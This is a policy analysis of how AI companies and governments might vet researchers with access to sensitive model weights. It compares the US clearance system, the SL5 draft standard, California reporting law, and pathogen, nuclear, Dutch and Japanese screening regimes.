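DCSA is also turning to AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. The headline's "months to hours" presumably refers to particular tasks, since whole cases were still taking months that summer. DCSA's strategic plan also makes virtual interviews the default, which should save investigators a lot of travel. DCSA also wants a single record to follow each person through their career.

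Even a low error rate can put mistakes in many files. Suppose the software makes 50 decisions on each file, such as whether two addresses match or whether a debt belongs to the applicant, and gets 99 per cent of them right. If its mistakes are independent, about 40 per cent of files will contain at least one, affecting nearly 8,000 of the 20,100 applicants in the broad case. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the number falls to about 1,000.

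Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and human investigators make them too. The dangerous mistakes are the ones a reviewer cannot see. If the software wrongly flags an applicant for hiding a foreign job, the adjudicator can check the file and the applicant can object. But if it misses a real job at a Chinese military institute, the adjudicator may have no reason to look. Software may also mix people up more often when their names have several English spellings, which would affect Chinese researchers in particular. DCSA could measure both problems by having people redo a random sample of files without seeing the software's output.

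Automation would probably help AI researchers most if DCSA used it for other applicants' simple cases. A service called eVetting already adjudicates such cases automatically, and 39 of a targeted 68 agencies were using it by mid-2026. If software handled more of the applicants with clean records and no foreign ties, adjudicators would have more time for difficult cases. The 126-day wait could then shrink, and people would still judge whether, for example, an applicant's brother in Beijing is a security risk.

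### The pace of AI work

A 243-day wait is long in a field where some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A classified project might finish or change direction before a newly hired researcher could join it.

Staff also change jobs while they wait. There are no good public figures on how often researchers leave the leading companies, but if 20 per cent left each year, about 14 per cent would leave within 243 days. In the laboratory case, that is roughly 460 of the 3,350 applicants, and investigating those 460 would have cost $2.9 million. Those who moved to another cleared employer could continue, but the money spent on those who joined a start-up with no classified work would be wasted.

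Government agencies already lose time to clearance delays. The acting head of CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said in September that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting process. AI researchers seem especially likely to do the same.

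The Institute for Law & AI studied how the government could bring in outside AI specialists during an emergency. It estimates that a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence information can take from six months to more than a year, and that even the faster hiring routes take three to six months. It recommends clearing a reserve of specialists in advance and creating a fast track for crises, with more investigators and interim clearances.

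Clearing people in advance makes sense for a few hundred specialists whom the government knows it may need. It works less well for a whole industry, because nobody can say which doctoral students will be working on sensitive projects in two years. People who already have clearances can move between employers quickly. Within the Pentagon's system, officials take about two days to accept an earlier clearance decision. But an unresolved alert can delay a move, so an engineer with a disputed debt could wait longer for permission to change projects than she would take to find a job that requires no clearance.

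## Narrower screening tied to access

A company could avoid most of these queues by vetting only the people who could do serious damage. The government grades its jobs similarly. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes "public trust" positions, whose holders see no classified information but could still harm government operations or public confidence. For some other government jobs, an applicant may only have to complete a questionnaire and, once approved, enrol in continuous vetting. An AI company could use a short check for most staff and a long one for the few who can copy model weights.

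### Technology control plans

Companies that handle export-controlled technology often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the technology and under what conditions. Just Security recommends one for every leading AI company whose foreign staff might come across controlled information. The Commerce Department looks for plans that cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

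An AI company would have to adapt the usual approach to information security. An aircraft manufacturer can log who opens a blueprint, but an unreleased AI model may produce controlled information that was never in a file. A Just Security article therefore proposes that companies log staff prompts to their internal models and the models' responses.

The vetting would have three tiers. For most foreign staff, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would undergo a review of their "substantive contacts", a term from the rules on military technology. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards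 would face something like a clearance investigation.

Suppose a laboratory with 5,000 technical staff put 100 people in the top tier and 400 in the middle one. If detailed reviews wrongly rejected 2 per cent of trustworthy people, the company would wrongly reject about 10 people, compared with about 100 if it reviewed all its technical staff. The roughly 1,650 non-citizens would also remain eligible for most work. Just Security accepts some exceptions to this eligibility, because the government refuses licences to share military technology with Chinese citizens. A company would probably have to exclude Chinese citizens from tests designed to make a model produce weapons information.

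The company would make the final decision, and the Just Security proposal includes no appeal. The tiers also depend on the company knowing in advance what is sensitive. That is fairly easy for weights, but a researcher in the lowest tier could unexpectedly discover a dangerous training method.

### The Security Level 5 standard

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading AI companies, wants much stricter vetting. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect AI systems against a state that devotes up to $1 billion and years of work to a single operation.

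The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. At level 3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4 they must also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. Level 5 is for people with custody of the weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

However, this screening would ask a lot even of people at level 1, who cannot reach anything very sensitive. They would have to fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's long questionnaire. The company would rescreen them every 18 months, and level 5 staff every 13 months, whereas clearance holders update their questionnaires every five years. If the private form took as long as the official estimate for the SF-86, 5,000 employees would spend at least 8,300 hours a year on it.

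A later version, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, no longer mentions the private form. It concentrates on people with unescorted access to the isolated systems that hold the weights, and describes two ways to vet them. The government could investigate and judge them under its existing powers. The task force considers this the strongest option, but it might require a new law. Or companies could run the five-level system themselves, ideally with information from the government. Neither version of the screening rule describes an appeal.

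Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits. A company can phone an applicant's former manager, but it cannot check whether the manager works for a foreign intelligence service. They also leave open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard and whether companies can legally do the monitoring in California and Illinois.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must take responsibility for these companies' security instead of leaving it to business judgment. That principle favours the government option. The president could, for example, order agencies to share more of what they know about foreign recruiters.

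The standard's technical controls may be more valuable than its questionnaires. Two level 5 employees must be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times. If 2 of 100 such employees were insiders and the company paired people at random, a given pair would have a 1 in 4,950 chance of both being insiders. Insiders could try to get the same shifts, so the real risk would be higher.

The standard also sets a physical limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, copying a 2,000-gigabyte model over a connection limited to one gigabyte a day would take more than five years. These controls restrain an insider whom no background check would catch, without requiring anyone to disclose a debt or a psychiatric diagnosis.

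They could be expensive, though. RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and shut out small companies.

### California's rules on background reports

Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates reports on people's character, reputation and way of life. The Act applies mainly when an employer hires an outside firm to prepare one. *Civil Code section 1786.16* requires the employer to tell the candidate in a separate document who will investigate and what they will look into, and to get written consent. The candidate can tick a box to receive a copy, which the employer must send within three business days of getting the report. These rules do not apply if the employer already suspects the person of misconduct.

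The *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* also protects candidates against mistakes. An investigator who hears something damaging from a neighbour must try to confirm it with an independent source, unless the neighbour is the best source. The report generally can't include adverse information more than seven years old, or an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. If the candidate disputes an item, the firm normally has 30 days to check it, and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. Candidates can't waive these rights, and an employer that breaks the Act owes the candidate at least $10,000, except in class actions.

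Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that works against economic espionage, wants Congress to override the Act for checks on foreign influence. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that employers should not have to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. The concern is reasonable, because if a candidate really were a spy, a report linking them to a particular Chinese recruiter would reveal what investigators knew, and the candidate could warn the recruiter.

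But Lyons exaggerates when he says the law prevents companies from making these assessments. The reporting firm can keep its human sources confidential unless the candidate sues. A company can also use its own staff to interview references and assess foreign ties, and the Act does not generally entitle the candidate to see the result. The main exception is public records such as convictions and lawsuits. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, notes that the Act covers these even when an employer searches for them itself. The burden therefore falls mostly on smaller companies without their own investigators.

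To keep outside reports secret, Congress would have to change the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act as well as override the California law. The Act normally requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it.

Suppose Mei, the engineer with parents in Chengdu, applies for a job that involves access to model weights. The outside firm that screens her confuses her with someone of the same name who worked at a Chinese military institute. If she gets a copy of the firm's report, she can show that she was at school in California at the time. Otherwise, she may never learn why the company rejected her, and the mistake could appear in the next report too.

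Just Security suggests a narrower override, limited to certain procedures and a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. An even narrower change would keep notice, consent and the right to dispute facts, but let the employer remove details that would expose an investigation. Lyons's proposals are much broader and include foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which could cover a professor who studies machine translation.

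Some of Lyons's other ideas would ask less of innocent people. The government would publish a list of foreign recruitment programmes and front organisations that work for intelligence services, and make it a crime to knowingly accept their money. A company could then ask staff a specific question about payments instead of a vague one about loyalty. He also proposes protecting Chinese researchers who report pressure from their government. Ordinary vetting gives someone whose brother is under threat in Beijing a reason to hide the problem, but this protection would give her a reason to ask for help.

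### When the government recommends and the company decides

The California Act covers people who prepare reports for a fee, so a free recommendation from a federal agency would probably fall outside it. A constitutional claim would depend on whether officials were responsible for the company's decision. The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that the government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice was really the government's.

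In a closely comparable case, *Mathis v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1996), the Ninth Circuit ruled against workers whom a utility had excluded from a nuclear plant after a drug investigation. Federal rules required the company to control access, but it had applied its own standards. An AI company that receives a recommendation, considers other evidence and makes its own decision would probably be in the same position.

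The answer could change if the company had little choice. In *Merritt v. Mackey* (1987), the same court let a counsellor at a private organisation pursue a due-process claim after officials made the organisation's funding conditional on his dismissal. A researcher would have a similar argument if the Commerce Department threatened to withhold an export licence unless her employer removed her from a project.

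If Congress overrode California's law, companies' vetting could also become subject to constitutional limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that allowed private railways to give certain drug tests but did not require them. It held that constitutional limits applied, partly because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and had a right to the results. A court could well reach the same conclusion if Congress overrode California's protections so that companies could vet staff and share the results with the NSA.

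A record of every recommendation and the company's response would help a researcher prove what officials had done. If the company had followed all 200 recommendations, that would suggest they were really orders, although it could also mean the advice was good.

### People who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States already screens some private scientists whose work is unclassified. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required laboratories to obtain government approval for anyone with access to listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) traces this requirement to the Bioterrorism Act of 2002.

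The FBI checks applicants' fingerprints and a short form against criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and the health or agriculture department makes the decision. The law lists most of the reasons for refusal, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution, and reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Non-citizens can qualify, but citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism generally can't unless they are permanent residents.

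The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates these laboratories, counted 8,902 active assessments in 2024 and 18 people denied access. An assessment lasts up to three years, so roughly 3,000 people would need a new one in any given year. If the 18 denials all occurred in 2024, the denial rate was about 0.6 per cent, below the 1 to 3 per cent commonly quoted for clearances. The figures do not show whether the checks stopped an attack, or how many people never applied because they expected to fail.

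A rejected scientist has 180 days to appeal in writing to the department, and can then go to court. The government may show a judge sensitive evidence that the scientist can't see. Still, a scientist rejected because of a conviction can dispute a definite fact, which is easier than proving that a relationship with a brother in Beijing poses no risk.

These checks are a poor defence against someone with a clean record who becomes dangerous later. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The case led to calls for a national reliability programme with psychological assessments and close monitoring of everyone who handles these pathogens.

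The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on misuse of biology, recommended against such a programme in May 2009. It concluded that the burden on research was not justified because there was not enough evidence that the extra measures would identify dangerous insiders. The board was also concerned that the programme could drive scientists out of the field. It preferred strengthening existing checks and encouraging laboratory staff to report worrying behaviour.

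The government later adopted a narrower version of the idea. Since 2013, laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens have had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and continue to assess it afterwards. Each laboratory designs its own assessment, so someone who works with anthrax may face different questions at different universities. A biologist who studies a less dangerous listed toxin usually needs only the FBI check.

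### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plants screen more intensively, and the operating company decides who may enter protected areas without an escort. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, the company verifies a worker's identity and recent jobs, checks credit and criminal records, asks about reputation and arranges a psychological assessment. Staff learn to watch for troubling changes in colleagues, and workers take random drug and alcohol tests. Workers need not be citizens, but the company must verify a foreign worker's immigration status.

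A company that refuses access must give the worker its reasons, let them provide more information and arrange an impartial review by managers who did not make the original decision. The worker has no access during the review. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit held that the rules also allowed a union at Exelon, a large plant operator, to take disputes about access to an independent arbitrator. No public national figure seems to exist for how many people lose access or win a review.

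Companies share information about access decisions, so a worker doesn't have to start again at every plant. But one plant's refusal can then harm the worker's chances at all the others. This would be a serious danger in AI, where five companies employ many of the people in the laboratory case.

These are the rules as of early 2025. That May, President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, including those on reactor security, within 18 months, so some details may have changed.

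### The Dutch bill

The Netherlands may soon screen researchers, students and technical support staff at universities and research institutes before they work with sensitive technology. The screening, under the Dutch government's *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, is meant to stop them from passing on technology in ways that threaten national security. In Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*, the justice minister says foreign powers send researchers to the Netherlands and put pressure on those already there.

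Justis, a government screening authority, would do the checks. Computable reports that ministers expected about 8,000 a year, more than in the whole laboratory case. Dutch administrative law normally lets people challenge a government decision first with the agency and then in court, but there are no results to judge yet.

Universities are open to screening in principle, but they consider the bill unworkable and disproportionate, and the expected processing times unrealistic. An official advisory board on regulatory burdens found the proposal insufficiently justified, according to a link in a 2026 letter from the Dutch government to parliament. The letter also refers to advice from the administrative-law division of the Council of State, which hears appeals against government decisions. Ministers originally hoped the law would take effect in mid-2027, but it does not appear to have passed.

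The bill is meant to protect knowledge as well as objects, so its reach depends heavily on what counts as sensitive technology. A list that included machine learning in general would cover students working on weather forecasts, while one that named only particular code-breaking techniques would miss unexpected discoveries.

### Japan's clearance law

Japan's Act on the Protection and Use of Critical Economic Security Information took effect on 16 May 2025. It extended clearances to many more company employees, but only for information that the government holds and has designated, such as details of weaknesses in essential infrastructure or supply chains. A Japanese company can therefore develop its own AI model without clearing its staff, unless it wants access to this information.

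The Cabinet Office normally investigates applicants, and the ministry that holds the information decides whether to clear them. Investigators ask about links to espionage or terrorism, criminal record, past mishandling of information, drugs, mental illness, alcohol and finances. They also ask for the nationalities of close relatives and people who share the applicant's home. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and leaking the information is punishable by up to five years in prison.

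The law gives applicants some protections that American contractors lack. Investigators need the applicant's consent. The employer learns whether an applicant refused or failed the assessment, but not the details in the file, and may not use either result for other purposes, such as dismissal. A rejected applicant can complain to the ministry, but that is a much weaker remedy than a hearing before an independent judge.

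The system is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents leaks or whether employers are fair to people who refuse screening. An employer can easily cite another reason for passing someone over for promotion.

### What would transfer to machine learning

| System | Who undergoes screening | What the check covers | Who decides | Appeal | Status and known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology control plan with tiers | Foreign staff, with most scrutiny for access to weights | Status and lists, then foreign contacts, then a near-clearance investigation | The company | None proposed | Established in other industries; a proposal for AI |
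| Security Level 5 | Staff at five levels of access | Questionnaire, monitoring and, for the top levels, interviews | The company or the government | None in the screening rule | Draft; no results |
| US pathogen checks | Everyone with access to listed agents | Fingerprints and a mostly fixed list of disqualifying facts | Health or agriculture department | Written appeal, then court | In force; 18 denials and 8,902 active assessments in 2024 |
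| US nuclear plants | People with unescorted access | Records, reputation, psychology, drugs and alcohol | The plant operator | Reasons and an impartial internal review | In force, under revision; no national results found |
| Dutch bill | Researchers, students and technical staff in sensitive fields | Risk of passing on sensitive technology | Justis | Probably the agency, then court | Not yet law; about 8,000 checks a year expected |
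| Japanese law | Company staff who need designated government information | Seven subjects, including foreign links and finances | The ministry that holds the information | Complaint to the ministry | In force since May 2025; too early to judge |

The nuclear plants' review procedure would be the easiest to copy. An AI company could adopt it without a new law, and it would take little time. If the company rejected 10 of the 500 people in the example of detailed reviews, reconsidering each case for 20 hours would take only 200 hours in total. The reviewer should have no role in the project, since a manager who urgently needs the job filled might prefer to replace the researcher.

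The pathogen system shows that the government can screen thousands of researchers in unclassified work without excluding every non-citizen. Its list of disqualifying facts would suit a basic check because applicants can largely predict the result. But the list would be weak against a foreign intelligence service, which can choose people with no criminal convictions. It would probably have cleared Linwei Ding when he joined Google in 2019.

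Pathogens are also easier to define than dangerous ideas. A laboratory director can list who has a key to a freezer, and an AI company can list who has permission to copy a model's weights, but nobody can list the people who might discover a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

Japan's practice of separating clearance from employment would work well at a large AI company. An engineer who refused the detailed questionnaire could still work on products that do not require access to model weights. The practice would help less at a ten-person start-up where everyone has access to the model. Such a start-up could limit what any one person can copy, which would also protect it against an employee who passed every check.
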